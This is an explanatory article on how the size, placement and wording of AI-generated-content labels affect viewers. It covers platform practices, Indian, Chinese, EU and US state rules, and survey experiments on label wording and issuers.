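# How the size, placement and wording of AI labels change what viewers believe

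## What an AI label is and what it is supposed to change

An AI label is a notice, on or beside a picture, video, sound recording or text, that artificial intelligence made or altered it. TikTok was labelling the output of its own AI tools by 2023, YouTube and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) followed in 2024, and China and the European Union have since added labelling requirements to their laws. Labels were introduced because anyone with a phone can now generate a scene that looks like a recording of a real event, and people scrolling past it have little to help them tell the difference.

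The purpose of the label is less settled. When Instagram tightened its rules on 2 December 2026, it explained that people who come across realistic content "want to know whether it was made with AI" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). That aim concerns only the content's origin. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms, goes further. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) explains that the relevant provision covers synthetic media that "falsely appears authentic or truthful", so lawmakers had in mind the false beliefs about the world that a convincing fake creates. A label can inform people about origin without correcting those beliefs.

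The word "label" also covers two different things. A visible label is a notice on or beside an item. Provenance metadata is information in the item's file about how the item was made, and viewers see it only if an app reads and displays it. China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) makes the same distinction between "explicit labels", which users can clearly perceive, and "implicit labels" in the file's data, which they cannot easily perceive. The English text used here comes from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

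The best-known provenance metadata, called Content Credentials, follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The software that makes a picture records in the file that it did so, computes a hash (a short string that depends on every part of the data) and signs it cryptographically. If someone later alters the picture or the record, a checking program can detect the mismatch, which is why Fortune (2024) described the system as tamper-evident. But anyone can delete the whole record, and the picture then looks like an ordinary photograph that never had one.

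### One picture, from generator to phone

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of commuters wading through a flooded underground station. OpenAI's software attaches a disclosure to the picture, both as C2PA metadata in the file and as SynthID, a watermark developed by Google. The watermark is a pattern in the pixels too faint to see, which a matching detector can recognise. According to the EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, OpenAI now embeds this watermark in what its tools generate.

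He then has to pass the file on with the disclosure intact. If he uploads the original to TikTok, the metadata stays with it. If he takes a screenshot first, his phone creates a new file with no record of OpenAI. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) acknowledges that labels may disappear when people re-upload or edit content elsewhere. As a backup, the company has added an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read.

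Say he uploads the original, with the caption "Third flood this year, and the city cut the drainage budget." TikTok's software reads the Content Credentials and prints "AI-generated" under the account's username, as MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024) described the feature at launch. Metadata can't change what a viewer believes until something displays it. Viewers can check for it themselves by asking Google's Gemini about the picture or uploading it to OpenAI's checking page, but only those who already suspect something will bother. China's rules require platforms to alert users, with wording that depends on the evidence. Platforms must tell users that a file is synthetic if its metadata identifies it as such, that it might be if only the uploader says so, and that it is suspected to be if the platform merely detects traces of AI.

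A woman scrolling to the post on a train has to notice two small words while the water and the caption compete for her attention. Platform statistics make it easy to confuse displaying a label with someone noticing it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) counts a "label view" whenever an app renders the label, and a "label action" when a user does something such as clicking on it. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram logged more than 1 trillion label views and more than 60 million label actions, or about six actions for every 100,000 views. The number of people who read the label lies somewhere between those counts, but neither shows how many did, because people can scroll past a label without looking at it or read it without tapping.

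A viewer who notices an AI label may still not know what it means, because platforms define AI content differently. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's definition, which covers anything that machine learning "generated or modified", and that of the art site Pixiv, which covers only work in which AI carried out all or most of the production. In 2024, Meta's software put "Made with AI" on any picture whose metadata recorded AI involvement, including photographs with small retouches. Photographers protested, and in July Meta changed the words to "AI info" but kept labelling the same pictures (PetaPixel, *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*, 2024). Drafters of an EU code have proposed separate icons, "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED", to distinguish content made by AI from content altered by it.

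Finally, she has to use that information when deciding what to believe. She may read the label, understand it, and still believe that the station flooded, because she knows it rained all night.

### Which steps a designer can reach

A label's size mainly affects whether people notice it, though a very large label might also strike them as a warning. Placement affects this too, as well as whether the label survives copying. Words burned into the picture stay with it unless somebody crops them off, while words that an app displays beside the picture don't travel with a copy. Wording affects how people understand and use the label. A process-based label describes how an item was made ("AI-generated"), and a harm-based label warns that it may deceive ("Misleading", "Manipulated"). *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction, but calls the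 warnings "impact-based". If the station picture is labelled "AI-generated", the woman still has to work out for herself whether there was a flood. "Misleading" gives her most of the answer, but somebody has to have checked the picture first.

A label's size and wording don't affect whether anyone attaches it. Label coverage, the share of AI-generated items that carry a label, is far from complete. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, was concerned by reports that only a portion of the output of Meta's own AI tools is properly labeled. Metadata can improve coverage because the platform doesn't have to rely on uploaders to be honest, but it doesn't help viewers notice, understand or use the label.

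Because a disclosure has to pass every step, losses multiply. Suppose a platform labels 30 of every 100 AI pictures, half of the viewers notice the label, and four in five of those understand it. The message then gets through in 12 of every 100 viewings (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). A notice so large that nobody could miss it would double that to 24, but 70 viewings would still involve no label. The same limit applies to any size mandate, a rule that sets a label's minimum dimensions, such as the notice covering 10% of the picture that India proposed and then abandoned. In most experiments the researcher puts the label on the screen, so the results describe only what happens from display onwards.

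### What experimenters measure

Researchers ask viewers several questions about an item, and a label may change some answers but not others. The table lists the usual questions for the station post, with invented average answers on a scale from 0 ("certainly not") to 1 ("certainly").

| Outcome | Question | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI made the item | Did AI make this picture? | 0.35 | 0.80 |
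| Perceived authenticity | Did the flood in the picture really happen? | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of a claim | Did the city cut the drainage budget? | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attitude | Should the city spend more on drains? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sharing intention | Would you share this post? | 0.20 | 0.19 |

A label with these results fully meets Instagram's standard but barely meets that of the Digital Services Act. The viewers' response is understandable. They have learned that no camera took the picture, and they treat it as an illustration of a flood they have other reasons to believe in. They never relied on the picture as evidence for the budget claim. They may be right, since people use AI to illustrate real events, and genuine photographs circulate under false captions.

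Perceived authenticity, or how far a viewer believes the depicted event happened, needs careful measurement because questionnaires often ask only whether an image is "real". A viewer who answers "less real" after seeing a label may mean that the event did not happen, or only that the image is not a photograph. Questions about sharing intention record what people say they would do, which may differ from their actual behaviour.

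Experimenters test a label's effect by randomly assigning participants to see the same item with or without the label. The two groups are then alike on average in age, politics, suspicion of AI and everything else, so if their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the label caused the difference.

Studies use different scales, some from 1 to 7 and others from 0 to 100, so raw differences are hard to compare. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose answers to the flood question have an SD of 0.25, and a label lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.65. The effect is 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2 SD, which researchers by convention call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the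 42nd, which is more sceptical than before but well within the ordinary range of opinion.

Labels may also change what people believe about unlabelled items. If some posts in a feed carry a warning, a viewer may assume that somebody has checked the rest and believe them more, which is called the implied truth effect. When AI labels make unlabelled items seem more authentic, this is called the implied authenticity effect. It matters most when few AI-generated pictures are labelled, because many of the unlabelled pictures are then AI-generated too. Viewers may also pay less attention to labels, or respond to them less, as they see more of them. An experiment that shows each participant a single label cannot detect this label fatigue.

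### How the platforms label now

Labelling is common but not universal on large platforms. Gao and colleagues examined the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that 18 disclose or label AI-generated content. Kusters and colleagues note that LinkedIn relies on Content Credentials.

On Facebook and Instagram the label now reads "AI content", according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Since 2 December 2026 Meta has required labels on realistic still images as well as realistic video and audio, and it limits the reach of posts that omit them, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). Placement depends on how much AI did. According to Meta's help page, which predates the December change, a notice appears directly on a post if signals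 in the file show that AI created it, but only in the options menu if they show that AI modified it. Meta also labels whole accounts that feature an AI-generated person. Instagram introduced the label "AI-generated profile" along with a loss of reach for accounts that omit it, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. The Facebook label is "AI-generated Page".

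TikTok applies AI labels based on creators' own declarations, detection software and Content Credentials, and had labeled more than 1.3 billion videos by November 2025. The label now gives some indication of which of these it came from, so a viewer can tell a creator's declaration from TikTok's own inference.

In May 2026, YouTube moved its labels for realistic AI content. According to its post *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label now appears directly below the player on long videos, above the description, and over the picture on Shorts, the platform's vertical clips. For animated, plainly unrealistic or slightly altered videos, the disclosure stays in the expanded description. If a creator declares nothing and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, the company applies the label itself. The creator can change that status except in a few cases, such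 as when C2PA metadata identifies the video as fully AI-generated. YouTube called the new positions more prominent. PC Gamer's *YouTube says it's making AI-generated content labels more prominent* agreed about the position, but said the labels looked "pretty tiny" in the company's promotional video and enlarged them so readers could see them.

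## The size and placement rules governments have written

YouTube can call its labels prominent while a magazine calls them tiny, because "prominent" has no agreed measure. A government can settle such disputes by setting a minimum size in its rules. China's minimum has applied since September 2025. India proposed one in October 2025 but dropped it less than four months later, and the European Union's AI law doesn't set one.

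### India's 10% draft

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released draft changes to its rules for online companies on 22 October 2025. The draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), would require companies whose tools can make or alter realistic content to put a notice on the output "covering at least ten percent of the surface area of the visual display". In an audio clip, the notice would have to run during the first 10% of the duration. Companies could not let users remove the notice. Those that broke the rules would risk losing safe harbour, the legal protection that keeps a platform from being liable for what its users post.

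The draft gave a specific number but left other requirements unclear. It set no minimum height for the letters, so a wide strip with small type might have passed, provided that viewers could tell immediately that the content was synthetic. It set no minimum time for a notice to stay on a video. It also let companies choose between a label and "permanent unique metadata", but required them to display whichever they chose, including the metadata.

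The 10% minimum also applied to toolmakers, but apparently not to social networks that merely host a file. Nishith Desai Associates (2025), an Indian law firm, read the duty as limited to content that people make or modify with the company's own tools. Social networks with more than 5 million registered users in India had to ask uploaders whether an item was synthetic, check the answers with software and show an "appropriate label or notice" clearly and prominently, with no minimum size. If someone made the flooded-station picture with a free model on his own computer and posted it on such a network, the network would have had to label it, but the label would not have had to cover a tenth of the frame.

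Much of the opposition to the draft was about how much content it covered. It defined synthetic information as anything that a computer had artificially created or altered so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". Nishith Desai Associates thought this could include autocorrected text and photographs with a filter. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video, pointed out that small newsrooms and independent journalists use AI to edit, caption and translate, and argued that the label would stigmatise their work.

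A fixed share also works badly across formats, as the law firm's audio example shows. A ten-minute recording would open with a minute of disclosure, while a 15-second clip would need only a second and a half, barely enough time to say "AI-generated".

The critics mostly accepted that some content needed labels. WITNESS wanted tamper-evident metadata to carry the details, with an icon, an opening notice or some other visible mark suited to the item. Nishith Desai Associates suggested visible labels for high-risk content and machine-readable markers for the rest. The trade associations Nasscom and BSA asked for a flexible approach in line with other countries' rules, according to BABL AI's *India's Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules on AI-Generated Content* (2025).

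### "Prominent", and then perhaps "continuous"

MeitY issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They dropped the 10% requirement. Companies must now ensure that synthetic content is "clearly and prominently labelled" (Freshfields, *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, 2026) and must embed permanent metadata or an identifier where feasible. According to Nishith Desai Associates (2026), companies can choose the label's size and format, as long as users easily notice it and can immediately identify the content as synthetic. An audio notice must come before the clip.

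When India's MeitY dropped the size requirement, it also changed the scope of the rules. The final definition leaves out plain text, routine good-faith editing and accessibility features such as subtitles, which addresses much of the complaint about holiday photographs. Unlike the draft's 10% rule, the labelling duty now also covers companies that only let people publish or share synthetic content.

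The only detailed account of why the government dropped the numerical size requirement is secondhand. According to MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* (2026), an unsigned staff report, a senior official said that technology companies had objected in consultations that a label of that size would leave less room for the content and make it less appealing to viewers. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, cited observers who thought the change allowed for technical and creative differences. Both explanations are plausible, but neither addresses whether a large label would keep people from being misled.

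Vague wording also has drawbacks. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* quoted a critic, Waghre, who thought a blanket percentage might have been impractical, especially for audio, but expected platforms to interpret "prominent" differently. Nishith Desai Associates worried that companies afraid of losing safe harbour might label so much that users would stop paying attention. Officials said they would give platforms time to build the necessary technology before strictly enforcing the rules, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026).

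Two months after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed tightening them to require that labels stay on screen for the whole duration of the content. The existing rule requires "prominent visibility in the visual display", and the new one would require "continuous and clearly visible display", according to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). A notice shown only in a video's opening seconds would no longer be enough. MeitY added the proposal on 21 April to amendments it had published on 30 March, and extended the deadline for comments to 7 May.

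The October draft had fixed a label's area but not how long it had to stay on a video. The April proposal set a duration but no area, so a small line of text in a corner could satisfy it if the text stayed legible from beginning to end.

Newspapers in August 2026 gave confusing accounts of whether MeitY had adopted the proposal for continuous display. The three-hour limit for removing unlawful posts had been law since 20 February, but on 6 August The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) presented both it and mandatory labels as new proposals. A day later, Singh, writing in The Pioneer, still gave the current limit as 36 hours. These stories appeared just as the junior minister Jitin Prasada described the government's measures to the lower house of parliament. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates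 faster takedown* (2026) reported his statement as an account of rules already in place. He outlined the February labelling duty, which requires clear labels and traceable metadata and does not mention continuous display.

Later that month a government official said that MeitY might bring one rule from the spring package into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). That rule would require platforms to follow the ministry's advisories and guidelines. MeitY would have little reason to separate it if the whole package were already law, so the continuous label was very probably still a proposal in late August. Nothing since then suggests that MeitY has adopted it, which leaves "prominent" as the Indian standard.

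### China's 5%

China's labelling Measures also call for "prominent" signs on pictures and at the start of videos, according to one English translation, *Methods for identifying synthetic content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). A companion document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (GB 45438-2025, 2025), gives the dimensions. "GB" marks a mandatory national standard, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes a full translation, describes such standards as having almost the same authority as law. The government issued this one on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September, seven weeks before India published its draft.

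On pictures and videos, the height of the label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the frame's shortest side. A label covering 5% of the picture's area would be far larger. The text must be in a clearly legible typeface, at an edge or in a corner. On a video, it must appear in the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. The company may also repeat it in the middle or at the end.

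The label must also contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", plus the Chinese for "generated", "synthesised" or both. The shortest version that complies is four characters long, "AI" followed by the two characters for "generated". The standard's picture and video examples use an eight-character phrase in the bottom right corner.

Labels on written text and beside chat windows have no minimum size. An audio label can be a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short), and it can come at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. At the standard's normal speaking rate of 120 to 160 characters a minute, the eight-character phrase takes three to four seconds to say. India's draft would have required a one-minute label on a ten-minute recording.

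Besides the visible label, the standard requires metadata that includes a number from 1 to 3 for how certain the origin is. These numbers correspond to the three alerts that platforms must show users. The standard also allows, but does not require, an invisible watermark in the content.

The edge-or-corner rule keeps the label off the subject of the picture but puts it where it is easiest to crop out. The two-second rule matters most to people who see only an excerpt, because a clip cut from the middle of an AI-generated video won't include the opening notice, whatever its size. India's April proposal would prohibit a label that lasts only two seconds, and China's standard would prohibit a small label even if it stayed on screen throughout.

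### Europe and the American states

The European Union regulates AI labeling through Article 50 of its AI Act. Companies that build generators must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Those who use AI to produce a deepfake must clearly disclose that the content is artificial, no later than a viewer's first exposure to it. The disclosure can be a watermark, a label or another contextual signal. WITNESS noted that the article sets no numerical requirement for labels and makes allowances for art, satire and journalism.

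A Code of Practice, which WITNESS helped to draft along with media organisations and companies, is meant to supply the details. WITNESS expected the article to become enforceable in August 2026, with the code in place by then. The drafting has focused on a common icon. The first draft, from December 2025, relied on an icon placed where people would see it from first exposure, rather than on minimum dimensions. The later proposal for two separate icons also concerns what the mark means rather than its size. A European publisher can therefore use a mark much smaller than China's minimum, as long as it is clear.

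Several American states set the size of labels in election material relative to the other text on the screen. Washington State's 2023 law on synthetic media in campaigning requires a statement that the image or video "has been manipulated". The letters must be easily readable and no smaller than the largest other text in the item, and in a video the statement must stay up throughout. California used the same formula in 2019.

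Requiring a disclaimer to be as large as the biggest text on screen can help it compete with a campaign's captions, but one large headline can make the disclaimer enormous. California repeated this rule in a 2024 law, and a maker of parody videos sued. The federal judge who blocked most of the law in October 2024 said that a notice of the required size would fill the whole screen in that case and in many others, drowning out the joke. WITNESS contrasts such narrow laws with California's 2025 provenance law, which requires AI developers, large platforms and camera makers to support and preserve provenance data but does not mandate visible labels.

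### One video under each rule

An ordinary vertical phone video is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. India's draft would have required a label to cover a tenth of that area, or 207,360 pixels. A label running the full width would have been 192 pixels deep.

China sets its minimum text height at 5% of the frame's shortest side, which is 54 pixels when that side is 1,080 pixels. Chinese characters are roughly square, so if each of the four characters in the shortest label takes up a 54-pixel square, the label is 216 pixels wide and covers 11,664 pixels, or about 0.6% of the frame. That is roughly one eighteenth of the area of the Indian band.

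Under the Washington rule, the space the label needs depends on the rest of the video. Suppose the largest caption uses type 120 pixels high, which is large but fairly common in short videos. "This video has been manipulated." has 32 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. If the characters are on average half as wide as they are high, the sentence needs 1,920 pixels of width at that size, so it runs to two lines.

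| Rule | Smallest label that complies | Pixels | Share of frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, October 2025 draft | band 1,080 × 192 | 207,360 | 10% |
| China, four characters | 216 × 54 | 11,664 | 0.6% |
| China, eight characters | 432 × 54 | 23,328 | 1.1% |
| Washington State, 120-pixel caption | two lines, 960 × 120 each | 230,400 | 11% |
| Washington State, 54-pixel caption | one line, 864 × 54 | 46,656 | 2.3% |

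The American rule can require more space than the draft India abandoned as excessive, or about a fifth as much, depending on the campaign's typography.

Duration widens the gap between India and China. India's draft did not specify whether the band had to stay up throughout a video, but if it did, it would fill 10% of the frame for all 30 seconds of a 30-second video. China's shortest label fills 0.6% of the frame for two seconds. Multiplying area by time makes the Indian notice more than 250 times as large. That ratio doesn't measure how many more people would notice it, since nobody needs 30 seconds to read two words.

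On a phone that shows the video seven centimetres wide, China's minimum gives characters about 3.5 millimetres high, while the Indian band would be about 12 millimetres deep. The Chinese characters are close to the size of ordinary printed text. The drafters may have chosen 5% to keep the label legible, but the standard gives no reason for the figure. Because all these sizes are proportions of the frame, the label shrinks with the picture. In a thumbnail two centimetres wide, the same characters would be one millimetre high, and the label would still comply but be hard to read.

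### Where the numbers came from

Neither India nor China appears to have published evidence for its figure. MeitY said that the potential for people to use generative AI to spread misinformation, manipulate elections or impersonate others had grown significantly (Onmanorama, 2025, citing Reuters), but that doesn't explain why a label should cover 10% of the picture rather than 5% or 20%. Nishith Desai Associates wrote that the rationale for 10% "is not specified and appears arbitrary". In the Reuters report, Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance and Policy Project called the proposal one of the first attempts anywhere to set a "quantifiable visibility standard". That is a fair description even though China's standard came a few weeks earlier, but it doesn't explain the choice of 10% either.

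The April proposal was no better supported. MeitY said it was extending the consultation so that people could examine the new wording, but ThePrint reported no explanation of why a label should last for the whole video.

Geopolitechs linked China's numerical standard to the industry's frustration with ambiguous rules that gave it little practical guidance. Nearly the opposite happened in India, where companies complained about a number and the government replaced it with an adjective. The two complaints are compatible, since companies can accept a precise rule much more easily when it requires only 0.6% of the screen. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* also cites the law professor Zhang Linghan, who said the labelling measures were meant to curb false and harmful information as far as possible without affecting the user experience. A small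 label shown at the edge of the frame for two seconds fits that aim, and suggests that the drafters considered how much a label would annoy viewers as well as whether they would notice it.

The opponents of the 10% label offered no measurements either. WITNESS called the overlay impractical and inaccessible and said it would not improve users' understanding, but its submission cites no test of a label that size. Nishith Desai Associates' warning about fatigue was a prediction. An experiment can test whether a larger label changes what viewers believe, but neither side of the Indian consultation seems to have based its argument on one.

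## Survey experiments on wording

Governments that set a label's size usually also choose some of its words. The words China requires, such as "AI" and "generated", describe how the content was made, while Washington State's "has been manipulated" comes close to an accusation. Researchers can test the effect of such wording by showing hundreds of people the same post with different words under it.

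### What people take the words to mean

Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand studied how people understand the terms used in AI labels in a 2023 working paper, *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* According to MIT Sloan, they surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, in four languages. Each participant received one of nine terms at random, read descriptions of 20 types of content and said whether the term applied to each.

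The descriptions varied in how the content was made and in its potential to mislead. *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a policy brief by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), gives examples. A computer-generated video of events that never happened is AI-made and misleading, while real footage spliced out of context is misleading without any AI. A family photo is not misleading when an AI tool has removed strangers from the background.

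Participants most consistently applied "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" to content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading. They applied "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content, however it was made. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" matched neither category closely. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" shifted its meaning from misleading to made with AI, perhaps because, as the policy brief suggests, mentioning AI makes people think about the method and ignore everything else. Age, education and familiarity with AI made little difference, but language sometimes did. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation.

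So people can tell a process-based term from a harm-based one. But the same participants said that either kind of label would make them less confident that the depicted events took place. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, so the next step was to show them labelled posts.

### Nine labels on misleading pictures

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans, 3,223 in October 2023 and 4,356 that December. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Each participant saw a screenshot of one social media post whose picture journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading, such as Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest in New York. The October experiment used 14 posts and the December one 29. A control group saw the post without a label, and everyone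 else saw it with a label in a small banner below the picture.

The October banners followed wording that platforms and lawmakers already used:

- "AI-Generated" described the post as containing "media that was generated using artificial intelligence".
- "Artificial" referred to "artificial content that has been edited or digitally altered".
- "Manipulated" referred to "media that was altered, manipulated, or fabricated".
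- "False" referred to "media that has been reviewed by independent fact-checkers".

In December the researchers built the banners from two parts. One described how the image was made, as either "generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered". The other warned that the image "could mislead people". Participants saw one part, both parts, or no label.

Participants first rated, on five-point scales, how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it and look for more information. They then answered unrelated questions about their moods or values, so that the label was no longer fresh in their minds. After that, they rated their belief in the post's claim, for example that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The December group also rated how believable, accurate, authentic and manipulated the picture was, and the researchers averaged these ratings, with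 the last one reversed, into a credibility score.

Every label lowered belief. The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations.

| Label | Belief in the claim | Credibility of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| *October 2023* | | |
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | not asked |
| "Artificial" | about −0.20 | not asked |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | not asked |
| "False" | −0.23 | not asked |
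| *December 2023* | | |
| AI-generated | about −0.23 | about −0.33 |
| Altered | about −0.17 | about −0.34 |
| Could mislead | about −0.21 | about −0.24 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Altered and could mislead | −0.28 | −0.39 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from averages in the paper. In December, for example, the AI phrase lowered belief by an average of 0.18 SD across the people who saw it alone and those who saw it with the warning. The effect was 0.10 SD smaller with the warning, so the phrase alone lowered belief by about 0.23 SD. The October figure for "Artificial" is calculated from the average over all four labels, assuming groups of equal size.

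The "AI-Generated" label's effect of 0.14 SD puts a typical viewer at about the 44th percentile of the control group, and the "Manipulated" label's effect of 0.27 SD at about the 39th. "Manipulated" had roughly twice the effect, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.02 to 0.24 SD. The gap between "AI-Generated" and "False" could have been due to chance.

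December's results weaken the idea that harm-based wording always warns more strongly. Used alone, "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief in the claim about as much as "could mislead people", and it lowered the credibility of the picture more. Part of the difference in credibility comes from the question itself, because viewers who have just learned that AI generated a picture should call it less authentic, whatever they think of the event. Combining the two phrases lowered belief the most, though by less than the sum of their separate effects.

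Engagement followed a different pattern. The October "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect on the intention to share (−0.04 SD, interval −0.15 to 0.08), like, comment or look for information. Each of the other three October labels reduced sharing, liking and information-seeking. The December AI label also had no detectable effect on any of the four (−0.07 SD for sharing). "Altered" had little effect apart from reducing people's interest in finding out more, by 0.17 SD. The five December labels reduced sharing by 0.11 SD on average, but many of the differences between individual labels and the control group were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

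Participants also rated the December AI label 0.65 SD higher than "could mislead people" for explaining how the content was made, and 0.21 SD higher for helping them understand whether it was true or false. In October, they had rated the AI label lowest on that second question. People seem to treat a statement about origin as evidence about truth, which helped them here because all of the posts were misleading.

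### Accurate words and strong words

Many AI pictures on an ordinary feed mislead nobody. Suppose a platform finds 1,000 AI-generated pictures, of which 100 are deceptive. If it labels them all "AI-generated", every label will be accurate, but viewers will trust the 900 harmless pictures a little less, including any that illustrate real events. Experiments with headlines, cited in the 2023 brief, found that an AI label lowers belief in true headlines as well as false ones. If the platform instead labels only the 100 deceptive pictures "Misleading", the harmless ones are unaffected, but someone has to review all 1,000, and some of the decisions will be wrong or disputed. Neither policy addresses real footage with a false caption if it covers only AI content.

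Wittenberg and colleagues give three reasons in the brief why a platform might still prefer process-based wording. Knowing where a picture came from may be valuable in itself. A platform can usually judge more reliably, and with less dispute, how an item was made than whether it is true. And people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral notice.

*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues against process-based labels because truthfulness and intent matter and technical origin doesn't. Its example is public health, where AI can help adapt complicated information to different audiences and a visible label would stigmatise useful material. The October and December results give this worry mixed support. The AI label lowered belief but barely changed people's willingness to share. Because participants were looking at fakes, these experiments couldn't show whether a label would undermine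 a truthful health poster.

A platform can also decide how prominently to label a video based on its subject, which is easier to judge than whether its claims are true. Gao and colleagues quote a YouTube policy from before the company's May 2026 redesign that kept most labels in the expanded description but added a more prominent one on the video itself for topics such as health, news, elections and finance. The wording still described how the video was made.

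### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta's 2024 AI label shows how a label meant to reduce harm can end up describing how content was made. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted real footage of President Biden with his granddaughter, edited into a loop that suggested inappropriate behaviour. According to Meta, the Oversight Board recommended that the company label altered media that could mislead instead of removing it. Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, which depended on signals of AI use in the file. The Biden clip, which prompted the label, was edited without AI, so the label would not have applied to it.

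The label also applied to many pictures that misled nobody. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* described photographers whose work was labeled after they used GenFill, a generative tool, for minor edits such as extending a background. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) noted that a picture could get the label even when AI had not touched 99% of it. "Made with AI" is process-based wording, but it is accurate only if AI did most of the making.

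According to Meta's account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the July change to "AI info" was meant to cover content that people had either made or edited with AI tools. The new label covers both by claiming less about the picture than "Made with AI" did, since it indicates only that viewers can tap for more information. Instagram's counts for October 2024 suggest that few people tapped.

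A vague term also leaves people to decide for themselves what it means. In *AI-Generated or AI-Modified?*, Jung, Hua and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 14 social media users. Some took AI-labelled posts for advertisements, some found them trendy, and some assumed they were fake. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is. Meta has since changed its label to "AI content", which again describes the post but doesn't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one.

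### Who gives the warning

Who issues a label might matter more to viewers than its wording. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested this in April 2025 with a representative sample of 1,018 people in the Netherlands. They wrote five false claims about climate change and five about immigration, and illustrated them with X's image generator, Grok. One picture showed the Frisian Islands under water. Each participant saw one post for at least 12 seconds, either unlabelled or with one of three notices: "Made with AI", a notice from fact-checkers, or a community note, where other users add context ("Readers added context").

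All three notices also said that the picture came from AI and that the post's claim was misleading, so each combined process-based and harm-based wording. Because only the named source differed, the experiment can't show which kind of wording works better.

On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in the false claim averaged 3.07 without a label, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-check and 2.69 with the community note. The picture's credibility fell in the same order, from 3.72 to 3.50, 3.46 and 3.33. None of these differences was statistically significant. After pooling the two topics, Weikmann and colleagues concluded that labels are ineffective.

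In the Dutch study, average belief was lower with each label, by about 0.12, 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations (SD), which is close to the American figures from October 2023 for "AI-Generated" and "Artificial". The Dutch groups had about 255 people each, against roughly 645 in October, so the same effect was harder to tell from chance. Wittenberg and colleagues also compared everyone who saw a label with everyone who did not. If the Dutch groups were about equal in size, the same comparison in the Dutch data gives a drop in belief of about 0.16 SD, which chance alone would produce about three times in a hundred. Nobody planned that test for the Dutch data, so it deserves less weight than the original test, but "no effect" is probably too strong a reading of the Dutch results.

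The labels' effects varied somewhat by topic. Among people who saw the immigration posts, the community note lowered belief from 3.31 to 2.56, or 0.37 SD, and it lowered the picture's credibility most among those with strong anti-immigration views. No label had a detectable effect for climate change. The immigration result comes from about 130 people per group, and the researchers made no prediction about topic, so it needs to be replicated.

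The experiment is also relevant to the argument that neutral labels work better on people who distrust fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' notice was not detectably more effective for participants who trusted fact-checkers, and the AI label did no better among people who considered AI objective.

### "Suspected AI, please verify"

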